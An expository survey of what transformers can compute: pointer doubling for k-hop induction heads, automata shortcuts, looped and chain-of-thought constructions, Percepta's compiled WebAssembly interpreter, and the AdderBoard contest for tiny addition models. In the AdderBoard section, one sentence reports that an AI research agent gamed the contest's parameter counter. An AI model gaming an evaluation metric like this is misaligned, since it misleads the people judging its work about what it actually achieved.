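In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky apply this idea to a task they call $k$-hop induction heads. The task repeats an induction head's lookup $k$ times, each time starting from the token just found. In baebcabebdea, the a before the final a is at position 6, so the first hop leads to the b at position 7. The b before that one is at position 4, so the second hop leads to the c at position 5.

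The construction starts with the two layers of the induction head, except that the second layer stores the position it found as well as the token. Each further layer doubles the number of hops, so sixteen hops take six layers. One head per layer and a constant width are enough, although the proof allows arbitrary functions at each position in place of small feed-forward sublayers.

The published theorem gives the depth as $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$, but the proof fails when $k$ is not a power of two. For $k = 3$, its formulas produce only two hops after three layers. Carrying the second pointer as described above repairs the proof, but the logarithm must then be rounded up instead of down.

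The training results also fit the rounded-up formula. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky trained small GPT-2-style models with two to six layers on strings of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet, with $k$ drawn at random from 0 to 16 and new strings used at every step.

| Layers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest $k$ learned with small error | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Since 16 was the largest value tested, the six-layer model might have handled larger values. Doubling both the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer. The models were at least 128 wide, which is more than the length of the text, so shallow models may have succeeded in ways that would not work on long inputs.

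Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky then compared the learned attention patterns with those in the construction. For a six-layer model doing 16 hops, the table shows how many hops back each layer attends in the construction, and the closest match for the trained head they examined.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | previous token | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Trained head | previous token | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

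The patterns match the construction everywhere except in layer 5. They come from one input, but averages over ten inputs were similar, and a four-layer model doing four hops also followed the construction. On 16 hops, that four-layer model got 61 percent of tokens wrong, and its later heads matched no number of hops well. This is good evidence that training produced a form of pointer doubling, but it is correlational, because no attention pattern was changed to see whether the answer would change too.

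Training can also produce a different method for the same task. With only 1,000 training strings, a six-layer model learned to make three hops by making one in each of layers 4, 5 and 6. It had enough layers to make the hops one at a time, whereas a four-layer model trained on the same strings did poorly.

The doubling depends on every position being able to look up any earlier one. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky prove, without unproven assumptions, that a recurrent network needs either $k$ layers or a width of order $N/k^6$ to solve $k$ hops on strings of length $N$. Similar bounds hold for linear-type attention, and for a single softmax layer that writes fewer than $k$ intermediate tokens. These bounds are weak for moderate sizes, since $N/k^6$ is only about 4 with a million tokens and eight hops.

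### Combining the steps of an automaton

Each new state of a finite automaton depends on the one before. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) avoid computing the states one symbol at a time by storing maps between states instead of the states themselves.

An elevator with three floors moves up one floor on the symbol U and down one on D, if possible. U can be written as the map (2, 3, 3), which lists the destinations from floors 1, 2 and 3, and D as (1, 1, 2). In the string UDDU, the first two symbols combine into (1, 2, 2) and the last two into (2, 2, 3). Applying these two maps in order gives (2, 2, 2), so the elevator ends on floor 2 wherever it started. The map for the second half can be computed without the result of the first half because it gives a destination for every possible starting floor.

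The transformer does the same for every prefix. In layer $l$, one head reads the map at the current position, and another uses the rotation of circle codes to read the map $2^{l-1}$ places back. The feed-forward sublayer composes the two maps. For each state, it detects where the earlier map leads and selects that entry of the later map. After layer $l$, each position holds the combined effect of the last $2^l$ symbols. Extra positions before the text hold a map that sends every state to the starting state.

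A string of $T$ symbols takes $\lceil \log_2 T \rceil$ layers, or ten for 1,024 symbols. For an automaton with $|Q|$ states, the width is $2|Q| + 2$. The softmax makes an error of at most 0.1 in each entry of a map. The feed-forward sublayer corrects errors of up to 0.25, so each layer outputs exact values and errors don't build up.

Some automata need even fewer layers. Krohn and Rhodes proved that every finite automaton can be split into simple parts. For solvable automata, the only parts are counters that wrap around and memory cells that keep or overwrite a value. One transformer layer can simulate either kind of part, so the total depth depends on the number of states and not on the length of the text. The width can be enormous, with a bound that grows double-exponentially in the number of states. For the elevator, Liu and colleagues found a construction that uses two layers for any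 number of floors, if the network can also take maximums over positions.

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols with the correct state at every position as the training target. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99 percent accuracy on every automaton, though many runs were unstable. In models trained on the elevator task, some heads averaged uniformly and others detected the last visit to the top or bottom floor, as in the two-layer construction. They do not claim that the networks as a whole match their proofs.

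Models that learned parity from 40-bit strings in which about half the bits were ones lost accuracy when the share of ones changed or the strings became longer. They probably counted the ones and then used a memorized table to tell odd counts from even ones, which would give wrong answers for counts that were rare in training. A recurrent network trained on the same task kept perfect accuracy.

### Regular languages and graphs with one set of weights

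In the network of Liu and colleagues, the rotation angles and the softmax scale depend on the text length $T$. These values are easy to compute, so the uniformity rules of Yang and colleagues allow them, but a single trained model has fixed weights. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses the same weights at every length and repeats a block of layers more times for longer inputs, which makes the network a looped transformer.

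Because its weights are the same in every round, the repeated block must compute which positions to combine each time. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a seven-layer gadget that divides small integers and returns the quotient and remainder. The block must also erase its temporary results from the residual stream so they don't interfere with the next round. Their model uses average hard attention and, unlike standard transformers, allows each sublayer to normalize a chosen subset of coordinates.

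The resulting network recognizes any regular language, meaning any language a finite automaton can recognize. For a string of $n$ symbols, it repeats a block of eight layers $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times and then applies nine more. If each layer can have its own weights, $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers are enough. By that formula, 32 layers handle strings of up to 64 symbols, and 80 layers handle up to about 262,000. Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000, figures that ignore the rounding in their formula.

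Graph connectivity is the question of whether a path leads from one given vertex to another. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ be true if some path of at most $2^\ell$ edges leads from $i$ to $j$. A path twice as long has a midpoint, so

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{for some } k,\ B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j).$$

One layer checks this condition for every triple $(i,k,j)$, and the next averages over $k$ to determine whether any midpoint $k$ satisfies it. For a graph with $n$ vertices, the network has $2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 18$ layers.

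Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers can handle graphs of up to 128 vertices and 80 layers up to 2.1 billion, which they call practically unbounded. But their construction uses one blank padding token for each triple of vertices. That is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 vertices and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion, so input length becomes the limit long before depth does. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky's version needs no such padding. It reads a list of edges, and its depth is proportional to the logarithm of the longest distance within a connected part of the graph, but its width grows as a small power of the input length. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites work by Saparov and colleagues reporting that larger graphs are harder to learn in practice.

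To test their result on regular languages, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers, without loops, to multiply sequences of permutations from A₅, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects. They measured the longest length $n$ at which a model still reached 95 percent accuracy, and fitted

$$\text{depth} = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8, \qquad n = 7.2\log_2(\text{width}) - 41.7 .$$

Doubling the solvable length therefore took about five more layers, while doubling the width added only about seven tokens to it. By these fits, a model of width 512 can handle 23 tokens with six layers and about 310 with 24 layers. Reaching 310 tokens with six layers would take a width of more than 100 trillion, though this is a long extrapolation from four widths between 128 and 1,024.

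The slope of 4.8 is close to the 4 in the construction, and Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the models learned something comparable. But with 24 layers the construction handles only 16 tokens, about a twentieth of what the trained models managed. The logarithmic growth supports the theory, but the similar slope is weak evidence that the models use the same mechanism as the construction, especially since Liu and colleagues' construction has a slope of 1.

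### Parity in two layers

Parity is also a regular language, so the methods above compute it in logarithmic depth. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, compute it at every length with two layers, two heads and width nine. They put a special token at position 0 for the classifier to read, and their position code contains $i/n$ and $(-1)^i$, where $n$ includes the special token.

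1. A uniform head in the first layer computes $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of ones. It also computes $1/n$ by averaging a marker on the special token.
2. The feed-forward sublayer marks the position whose number is $k$. It uses three hidden units that together form a tent-shaped function:

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(k-i-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(k-i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(k-i+1)}{n} = \begin{cases} 1/n & \text{if } i = k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

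3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more weight to even positions. Both average the marks, and the network subtracts the even head's result from the odd head's.

For 10110, $k$ is 3, so the mark is at position 3. The odd head gives it more weight and the result is positive. For 10010, the mark is at position 2 and the result is negative. When $n$ is even, the result is

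$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2},$$

where $c$ sets how strongly the heads prefer their positions. With $c = 1$, this is 0.042 for 10110 and −0.042 for 10010. Odd $n$ gives a more complicated formula with the correct sign.

An attention-only layer needs $n$ heads for parity because it has to build a function that changes sign at every count. This network doesn't need such a function because its position code already alternates between odd and even. It converts the count into a position and reads the code there. However, the resulting margin is small. With 999 bits, the output is only about 0.0000015 away from zero. Chiang and Cholak implemented the network and found it correct on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, but the probability it assigned to the correct answer was barely above 0.5. Layer normalization with $\varepsilon = 0$ removes that problem.

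### Lower bounds and their assumptions

The constructions give upper bounds on the depth a task requires. The table lists results in the other direction.

| Lower bound | Networks covered | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Everything they compute is in TC⁰ | fixed depth, about $\log n$ bits | none |
| They cannot multiply A₅ permutations | the same, polynomial width | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| They cannot decide connectivity | the same, polynomial width | L is not contained in TC⁰ |
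| $k$ hops need order $\log k$ layers | limited width and heads | one-versus-two-cycle conjecture |
| $L$ layers cannot compose $L$ functions | small networks with a causal mask | none |
| Some tasks need exactly $k$ layers | equivalents of C-RASP | none |

The theorem in the first row rules out a task only if the task lies outside TC⁰. Liu and colleagues show that A₅ multiplication lies outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, the class of problems solvable by logarithmic-depth circuits with two-input gates. Undirected connectivity lies outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ does not contain L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes this assumption about L as a common conjecture.

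Neither assumption had been proved as of August 2026. Each would imply that TC⁰ is smaller than polynomial time, which Kolaitis and Sengupta list as an open problem in their survey from that month. They also note that fixed-depth transformers of polynomial width can compute essentially everything in TC⁰. If TC⁰ equals NC¹, some fixed-depth network could therefore multiply A₅ permutations.

The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture concerns many machines that each hold a small part of a graph and exchange messages in rounds. According to the conjecture, the machines need a number of rounds proportional to $\log N$ to tell one cycle of $N$ vertices from two cycles of $N/2$. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky prove that such machines can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its depth, so a much shallower network for $k$ hops would disprove the conjecture. The conjecture was unproven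 when they published in 2024.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) gave the first lower bound for multi-layer networks that needs no such assumption. In its task, the text lists $L$ functions in reverse order and ends with a query. Each function after the first takes the previous function's result and a new number from the query. A network with a causal mask and $L+1$ layers can solve the task at a size that grows only as a power of $\log n$, but one with $L$ layers fails whenever the product of its number of heads, head width and precision is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$.

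The mask prevents pointer doubling here. To combine two functions in advance, a position would need a number from the query, which the mask hides because it comes later in the text. Without a mask, order $\log L$ layers are enough. The $k$-hop task has no hidden numbers of this kind, so masked networks can use doubling there.

The bound is unconditional but extremely weak at realistic sizes. For two layers and a million tokens, $n^{2^{-8}}$ is about 1.06, which rules out nothing. The theorem requires a product above 1,000 only when the text is longer than $10^{768}$ tokens. Chen and colleagues show that proving a comparable bound for networks without a mask would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

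*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves a finer result for the programming language C-RASP. Programs of depth $k$ recognize exactly the same languages as transformers with $k$ layers that round to fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. This exception lets attention heads count, which the heads in Li and Cotterell's model cannot do. For every $k$, some language is recognized by a program of depth $k$ but by none of depth $k-1$. This separation is unconditional, and in experiments the hierarchy closely predicted how many layers trained transformers needed on tasks with sequential dependencies. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) shows that a transformer width of about twice the number of variables in the program is enough. These networks cannot use pointer doubling on long texts, because a fixed number of bits outside attention cannot store an arbitrary position.

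## Running programs with a fixed stack of layers

Each added layer can double the length of the chain a network follows, but nobody can know in advance how many steps an arbitrary program will take. A program that counts down to zero from a 20-digit number takes up to $10^{20}$ steps. A single pass over $n$ tokens makes about $n^2$ query-key comparisons in each head of each layer, so the total work of a fixed stack grows only as a power of $n$. Pointer doubling and other shortcuts can skip steps in some programs, but the time hierarchy theorem from complexity theory implies that some problems take exponential time by any method. No weights let a fixed stack solve those problems in one pass. With about $\log n$ bits of precision, a fixed stack can solve only problems in TC⁰. Sah (2026) points out in *A CPU Inside an LLM* that loops without a fixed bound need a trace that the network can read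 back.

Two kinds of model get around the limit by running the same weights for a number of passes that depends on the input. A looped transformer feeds its output vectors back in as input, so everything in the residual stream carries over to the next pass. A model that writes a chain of thought passes on only the token it has just chosen. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so such a model has to write out its state over many tokens.

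### One instruction in a looped transformer

*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) gives weights that make a transformer work as a small general-purpose computer. The computer has a single instruction, SUBLEQ$(a, b, c)$, which is enough to write any program. It subtracts the number at address $a$ from the number at address $b$ and stores the result at $b$. If the result is zero or negative, the program jumps to instruction $c$, and otherwise it continues with the next one.

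The input is a row of columns, one per position. Some columns hold numbers and others hold instructions. A scratchpad column holds the data the network is working on, including the program counter (the address of the current instruction). In the following example, numbers have four bits and addresses have three.

| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | scratchpad | number | number | number | number | instruction | instruction | instruction |
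| Content | counter 5 | 0 | −1 | 5 | 3 | (3, 4, 7) | (4, 3, 5) | (1, 2, 7) |

An address code is the column number in binary, written with $+1$ and $-1$, so column 5 has the code $(1, -1, 1)$. Two equal codes have an inner product of 3, and two different codes have an inner product of at most 1. One pass through the layers does the following.

1. **Fetch.** The scratchpad uses its counter as the query. Column 5 scores 3, but so does the scratchpad, because its key is also the counter. The head therefore returns the average of the scratchpad's old content $r$ and the instruction $v$, and the feed-forward sublayer recovers the instruction by computing $r + 2\big(\tfrac{r+v}{2} - r\big) = v$. The scratchpad now holds (3, 4, 7).
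2. **Read the operands.** Two heads use the pointers 3 and 4 as queries and bring back the numbers 5 and 3.
3. **Compute.** Feed-forward sublayers flip the bits of 5 (0101 becomes 1010) and add 1 to get 1011, the four-bit code for −5. Adding 3 (0011) gives 1110, which is −2.
4. **Write.** Column 4 now finds its own address in the scratchpad. It attends half to itself and half to the scratchpad, and the same arithmetic replaces its 3 with −2. The other number columns attend only to themselves, so they don't change.
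5. **Branch.** The result is negative, so a flag becomes 1, and an if-then gadget sets the counter to 7 instead of 6.
6. **Round.** A last sublayer returns every entry to exactly −1, 0 or 1.

(Two signs in the published formulas need correcting for this to work, one in the write step and one in the test for zero.)

In the next pass, instruction 7 subtracts 0 from −1, stores −1 again and jumps to itself. The machine stays in this state for as long as the loop runs, which is how it represents a finished program.

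The cycle takes nine layers with two heads each. The rounding step prevents errors from accumulating between passes, so the program can run for any number of passes. Without the loop, the network would need a new copy of these layers for every instruction it executes. Giannou and colleagues also replace subtraction with a choice of other functions, such as matrix multiplication. Programs for approximate matrix inversion and for training a small neural network by gradient descent then fit in a loop of 13 layers.

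Each set of weights still has a limited memory. Three-bit addresses can distinguish eight columns, and a longer input needs longer addresses, so the width has to grow like $\log n$. A later looped design, *Loom*, fixes the size at 155 by 1,024 numbers and runs eight layers per step. It adds instructions, including ones for following a pointer and searching memory by content.

### Memory as a written log

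A model that writes tokens cannot overwrite them, so it has to keep its memory as a log of changes. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) uses such a log to simulate a word RAM, the idealized computer used in textbooks to count the steps of an algorithm. A word RAM stores its memory as $w$-bit words and can read or write the word at any address in one step.

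Suppose words have four bits, and the current instruction, number 5, adds 1 to the number at address 3. The log shows that the program wrote 5 to address 3 and later wrote 7 there. A head looks for entries with address 3 and selects the rightmost match, and a second attention step reads the value stored a fixed distance after that address. The result is 7, the current value. The feed-forward sublayers compute 8, and the model appends

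```
mem # 0011 # 1000   mem # 0000 # 0110   &
```

The first entry sets address 3 to 8. The second sets address 0, which holds the program counter, to 6. The last symbol marks the end of the step. The model writes one bit or symbol at a time. While writing, it keeps using the result it computed at the previous end marker, so half-written entries cannot interfere with the computation.

This instruction takes 23 tokens. With $w$-bit words, an instruction that changes a single number takes $4w + 7$ tokens, or 87 for 20-bit words. Multiplication, division and remainders don't fit into one pass, so the construction splits each into about $w$ smaller steps. The overhead is of order $w^2$ tokens per instruction, or of order $w$ if the program avoids those three operations. Words must be long enough to address the whole memory, so $w$ grows like $\log(n+t)$ for an input of length $n$ and a run of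 $t$ steps. Any method that writes out its words from a fixed alphabet needs at least order $w$ tokens, because a new word has $w$ bits.

Earlier constructions instead simulated a Turing machine, which can move along its tape only one cell at a time. Running a $t$-step word-RAM program that way can take on the order of $t^2$ tokens. For example, sorting $n = 10^6$ items takes about 20 million steps on a word RAM, up to a constant factor. A one-tape Turing machine provably needs on the order of $n^2/\log n$ steps, or about 50 billion.

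The word-RAM construction has fixed precision but a width of order $w^2$, so longer runs need a larger network. Making the width constant is difficult because each number must fit into a few coordinates, as the layer-norm hash allows, and the network must convert between that code and written bits. To find the last bit of $v$, the network uses attention to halve $v$. Each earlier position $j$ has the key $2j$, and the closest match gives $v/2$, rounded down. This works only if $v$ is no larger than the current position, so the simulated program first idles until the text is long enough. To find the next bit, the network must halve the result again at the next token, but the token just written carries only one bit, not the halved number.

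Li and colleagues give two ways to carry the number forward. The model can output vectors in place of some tokens (continuous chain of thought), or it can include one linear recurrent layer, which keeps a running state. With either change, constant width and about $\log n$ bits of precision are enough, at the same overhead for these instructions. Hybrid models already have linear recurrent layers, but these proofs also assume hard attention. It is still an open question whether an ordinary transformer of constant width can simulate a word RAM this efficiently.

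### How much each written token adds

In *Attention is Turing-Complete* (2021), Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic gave an early construction of this kind, which simulates a Turing machine. At each step, the network outputs the symbol the machine writes, the direction it moves and its new state. The sum of all past moves gives the current cell on the tape, and an attention head finds what the machine last wrote there. The proof uses exact fractions, and the number of digits they need can grow without limit during the run.

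Merrill and Sabharwal reduced the precision to about $\log n$ bits in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) and showed how the class of problems a transformer can solve depends on the number of tokens it writes.

| Tokens written for an input of length $n$ | Problems the transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| order $\log n$ | only problems in L (logarithmic memory) |
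| order $n$ | all regular languages, but nothing beyond context-sensitive languages |
| any power of $n$ | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A few extra tokens therefore add little. The last row is exact because the transformer can run $t$ steps of a Turing machine by writing about $t$ tokens, and an ordinary computer can reproduce the transformer's output in time roughly proportional to $t^2 + n^2$. The paper's Turing machine simulations assume that a layer can select which coordinates to normalize.

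The next table compares the constructions.

| Construction | Machine | Main assumptions | Cost of one machine step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Turing machine | unlimited precision, hard attention | one output |
| Giannou and colleagues | one-instruction computer | width and softmax scale of order $\log n$ | one pass through nine layers |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Turing machine | order $\log n$ bits, average hard attention | one token |
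| Li and colleagues, growing width | word RAM | fixed precision, width of order $w^2$, hard attention | order $w$ to $w^2$ tokens |
| Li and colleagues, constant width | word RAM | order $\log n$ bits, average hard attention, vectors or a recurrent layer | order $w$ to $w^2$ output steps |

### Percepta's interpreter

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) presents a transformer that runs compiled C programs. Tzamos built it with others at the company Percepta, whose blog, *Field Notes* (2026), advertises runs of millions of steps. The network has seven layers, a width of 36 and 18 heads per layer, so each head's queries and keys have two entries.

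The weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set into which compilers can translate C and C++. The program itself enters as tokens. To compute 3 + 5, it puts 3 and 5 on a stack, replaces them with their sum, and outputs the result. The network writes the four bytes of each result, followed by a token that records how the height of the stack changed:

| Instruction | Bytes written | Change in stack height |
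|---|---|---|
| put 3 on the stack | 03 00 00 00 | +1 |
| put 5 on the stack | 05 00 00 00 | +1 |
| add | 08 00 00 00 | −1 |

No instruction takes more than five tokens. To find the numbers to add, a head averages all past changes in height, and the network multiplies the average by the number of tokens to get the sum. Here the sum is 2, so the network looks up the values most recently written at heights 2 and 1.

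Each new token normally takes more computation than the one before, because every head compares its query with all earlier keys. When keys have only two entries, the highest-scoring key can be found faster. Each key is a point in the plane, the query is a direction, and the key with the highest score is the point farthest in that direction. This point lies on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make around all the points. Along the relevant side of the hull, the score rises to a single peak and then falls, so a binary search over $t$ keys finds the peak in about $\log t$ comparisons. For a million keys, this is about 20 comparisons instead of a million.

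The lookups use quadratic position keys. The post gives the key as $(2j, j^2)$, but the second entry has to be $-j^2$. With the query $(i, 1)$, the key as written gives the score $2ij + j^2$, which always favors the largest address. The post's method also averages the values of tied keys, which would mix an old value with the one that replaced it. Adding a small bonus to the second entry for later writes would solve this, since older writes to the same address would then fall inside the convex hull of the keys.

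Precision may limit the size of the memory. The score at the correct address is $j^2$, only 1 more than its neighbors' scores. 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent every whole number exactly only up to about 16.8 million ($4{,}096^2$), so lookups can fail at addresses beyond roughly 4,000. With 64 bits, the address limit is about 95 million.

Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens a second on a CPU, which is at least 6,000 instructions a second at five tokens per instruction. That is impressive for a transformer writing a long trace, but a single core of an ordinary processor can run billions of instructions a second if it executes the program directly. The network ran a compiled Sudoku solver on a famously hard puzzle in under three minutes, and it solved every puzzle in the benchmarks he used. This success reflects the compiled algorithm, so it is little evidence of whether models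 that learn from data can solve such puzzles.

The fast search finds only the top-scoring key, so it computes hard attention, but the code in the post uses PyTorch's standard attention module, which applies softmax. Tzamos doesn't know whether exact softmax attention can be equally fast, and suggests applying softmax to only the $k$ highest-scoring keys.

### Compiled or trained?

The post does not make fully clear whether the weights were trained or constructed. It says that the model "learns an interpreter", but the next sentence refers to compilation machinery for generating the weights. The post describes no training data, loss function or training run for the interpreter. *Loom*'s comparison of the two systems lists Percepta's weights as "Constructed or trained, unspecified".

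Given later evidence, the interpreter's weights almost certainly came from a compiler. Percepta released a code repository called transformer-vm, with the description "Compile programs directly into transformer weights". Sah lists the system as a specialized machine synthesized with mixed-integer linear programming, a method for optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Nothing Percepta has published identifies any part of the weights as trained. In the demonstrations, the user's program was still a sequence of tokens. The March post presents compiling that program into the weights, instead of supplying it as tokens, as a further possibility.

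Independent developers have reproduced the main mechanism. For *llm-as-computer*, the developer oaustegard compiled a stack machine with 55 instructions in which every instruction fetch and memory read is an attention lookup. The accompanying post, *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, reports that compiling the weights worked and that gradient descent, not the architecture, was the bottleneck.

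Another project, *WASM Interpreter Transformer*, also sets its weights without training. It uses quadratic scores even to choose which number to output. But it supports a much weaker claim than Percepta's. A separate program analyzes each WebAssembly program beforehand and puts information about it into the position codes, so part of the interpreter's work happens outside the transformer. The transformer also cannot run loops, because none of its 19 supported operations is a jump or branch.

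### What Turing completeness implies

A system is Turing complete if it can simulate every Turing machine when it has unlimited time and memory. Transformers are Turing complete in the sense that there is a set of weights with which a transformer can run any program given in the prompt, if its chain of thought can be unlimited in length. This rules out the common argument that a network that only predicts the next token cannot, in principle, perform some computation that an ordinary computer can. It also implies that no general method can decide from the weights and the prompt whether such an idealized system will ever finish, because that method would solve the halting problem.

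Real models and real computers both have limited memory, but models have much less. If a model can hold a million tokens, Li and colleagues' log has room for about 11,000 simple instructions on 20-bit words. At Percepta's five tokens per instruction, there is room for 200,000, which is fewer than a laptop runs in a millisecond.

Turing completeness is also easy to achieve. A computer with only the SUBLEQ instruction is Turing complete if its memory is unlimited, and so are recurrent networks with unlimited precision, so the property does not show that transformers are better than other architectures. Results on overhead are more informative, because two Turing-complete systems can differ by a factor of thousands in the number of steps they need to sort a list.

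The property belongs to an architecture, not to any particular trained model. The same theorem covers a network whose weights are all zero, which would write the same token forever. A February 2026 blog post from Poggio Lab at MIT overlooks this distinction. It moves from a proof that attention-based architectures can solve any problem a standard computer can, given enough time and memory, to the conclusion that large language models are "silicon computers that have learned their own operating system". The proof does not support the claim about learning. Giannou and colleagues speculate that models such as GPT-3 may contain similar subroutines, but warn that their design has nothing in common with how such models are trained.

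## Hand-set weights in working models

An interpreter with hand-set weights can add two numbers by running an addition program, but a transformer can add them directly with far fewer weights. AdderBoard is a contest, started in 2026, for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 percent accuracy. Papailiopoulos, who maintains it, first gave the task to two coding agents. Claude Code trained a network with 6,080 parameters, and Codex trained one with 1,644. Other people then made much smaller ones.

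The contest tests each entry on 10,000 random pairs of numbers and 10 edge cases, such as sums with long chains of carries. The entry must output the answer one digit at a time, and the code that runs it must work unchanged with any other transformer, so the weights have to do the arithmetic. Trained and hand-set weights have separate categories. The rules describe a hand-set entry as a constructive proof that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would produce those weights.

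The April 2026 table lists 10 parameters for the best hand-set network and 62 for the best trained one. Two smaller networks are not in that table. In March, Zarechnev (2026) trained a 57-parameter model from random starting weights, described in *MicroAdder*. In October, an AI research agent described in *Infinity Machine* (2026) designed a five-parameter model in eight minutes for $1.05. Both models get all 10,010 test sums right.

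### A carry as a decimal fraction

Carrying makes addition hard because a digit at the far right can change every digit of the answer. One way to find all the carries at once is to add up the lower columns as a decimal fraction. In 47 + 58, the units column sums to 15 and the tens column to 9. Measured in tens, the units are worth 15/10 = 1.5. This is at least 1, so the tens column receives a carry, and 9 + 1 = 10 leaves the digit 0. Measured in hundreds, the lower columns are worth 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05, so there is a carry again and the first digit is 1. The answer is 105.

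The weights on successive columns are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on. Attention can produce them with ALiBi, a position scheme that subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each step of distance. If that amount is $\ln 10 \approx 2.303$, each further step divides the attention weight by ten.

The developer alexlitz used this in a two-layer adder with hand-set weights, described in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*. The input is a start marker, the first number, a plus sign, the second number and an equals sign, with leading zeros added to short numbers.

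1. **Place values.** A head in the first layer attends to the three markers, with weights that fall tenfold per position. In both numbers to be added, the first digit gets the place value 0.1, the next one gets 0.01, and so on. The answer has one more digit, so its first digit gets the place value 1. The values stored at the markers restart the scale for each number and make it negative after the equals sign.
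2. **Products.** A gated feed-forward sublayer, which can multiply two quantities, multiplies each digit by its place value.
3. **Running total.** A uniform head in the second layer averages these products. For 47 + 58 they are 0.4, 0.07, 0.5 and 0.08, which sum to 1.05. The head returns this sum divided by the number of positions, and the network scales the numbers it compares with the sum in the same way, so the division has no effect.
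4. **Choice of digit.** The output score of each digit $d$ is $-|T - (d + \tfrac12)\,p|$, where $T$ is the total and $p$ is the place value of the next digit of the answer. The digit with the closest midpoint wins.

Each digit the network writes becomes part of its input, with a negative place value, so the input's total is always the amount still to be written.

| Digit to write | Place value $p$ | Total left $T$ | Closest midpoint | Result |
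|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 1 | 1.05 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Tens | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Units | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.045 and 0.055 tie | 5, after rounding up |

No part of the network stores a carry. The tens digits alone give 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, which would make the first digit 0, but the units add 0.15 and take the total past 1. The tie in the last row always occurs at the units digit, so the network needs a rule for rounding up there. A tie can also occur at an earlier digit, as in 50 + 50. Adding half of the smallest place value to the total breaks every such tie.

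Ordinary softmax would spoil the place values. Its weights sum to one, so while only the start marker is visible, that marker would get all the weight at any distance. The adder instead uses a variant with an extra 1 in the denominator:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_k e^{s_k}} .$$

A bias of −30 makes all the exponentials tiny, so the denominator stays almost exactly 1 and the weights keep their tenfold ratios. The total needs eleven decimal digits, but 32-bit numbers hold only about seven, so the adder uses 64-bit ones.

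Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, proposed shortening the decimal fraction to the weights 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and estimated an accuracy of 99.5 percent. That estimate holds for single digits, but a missed carry anywhere makes the whole sum wrong, so only about 96.4 percent of sums of random ten-digit numbers would be correct, which is below the contest's threshold. Adding a fourth weight, 0.001, raises this to about 99.7 percent. Liu also trained a 181-parameter network that uses short convolutions in place of attention, and its learned weights were roughly in the ratio 1 to 10 to 100.

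### Why "ten parameters" means little

AdderBoard counts distinct parameters, so a number shared by several places in the network (weight tying) counts once. Position codes count only if they are learned rather than fixed.

Both rules let an author move information out of the weights and into the design. Many entries use a sinusoidal position code with a period of 11. The matching digits of two ten-digit numbers are 11 positions apart, because of the plus sign between them, so both digits of a column get the same position code. Papailiopoulos lists lining up the columns as one of three abilities necessary for addition, and the code supplies it without adding to the parameter count. The ten-parameter network also computes its digit embeddings from a formula instead of storing them. A full description of the network would have to include that formula, the position code and the pattern of tied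 weights.

The parameter count for a single design can vary widely. alexlitz counts 95 nonzero entries in the adder above, or 36 parameters if identity mappings are not counted, and says other conventions and small changes would bring it down to 28, 22 or 12. A later version, *TinyAdder*, has nine parameters because each shared number is counted once and a built-in function generates the digits 0 to 9. Its code comments acknowledge "pushing the rules". The agent in *Infinity Machine* went further in its next session and gamed the parameter counter.

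The size of each number matters too, since a 64-bit parameter can hold as much information as eight 8-bit ones. The total length of the network's code and weights in bits would be a better measure of complexity, although it would depend on the programming language.

For the same reason, the contest is a poor measure of how much larger a trained network has to be than a hand-set one. Zarechnev puts the ratio at 1.43, comparing the 57-parameter model with hand-set designs of 36 to 40 parameters. The ratio rises to 5.7 if the comparison is with the ten-parameter entry.

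### Exact arithmetic inside a pretrained model

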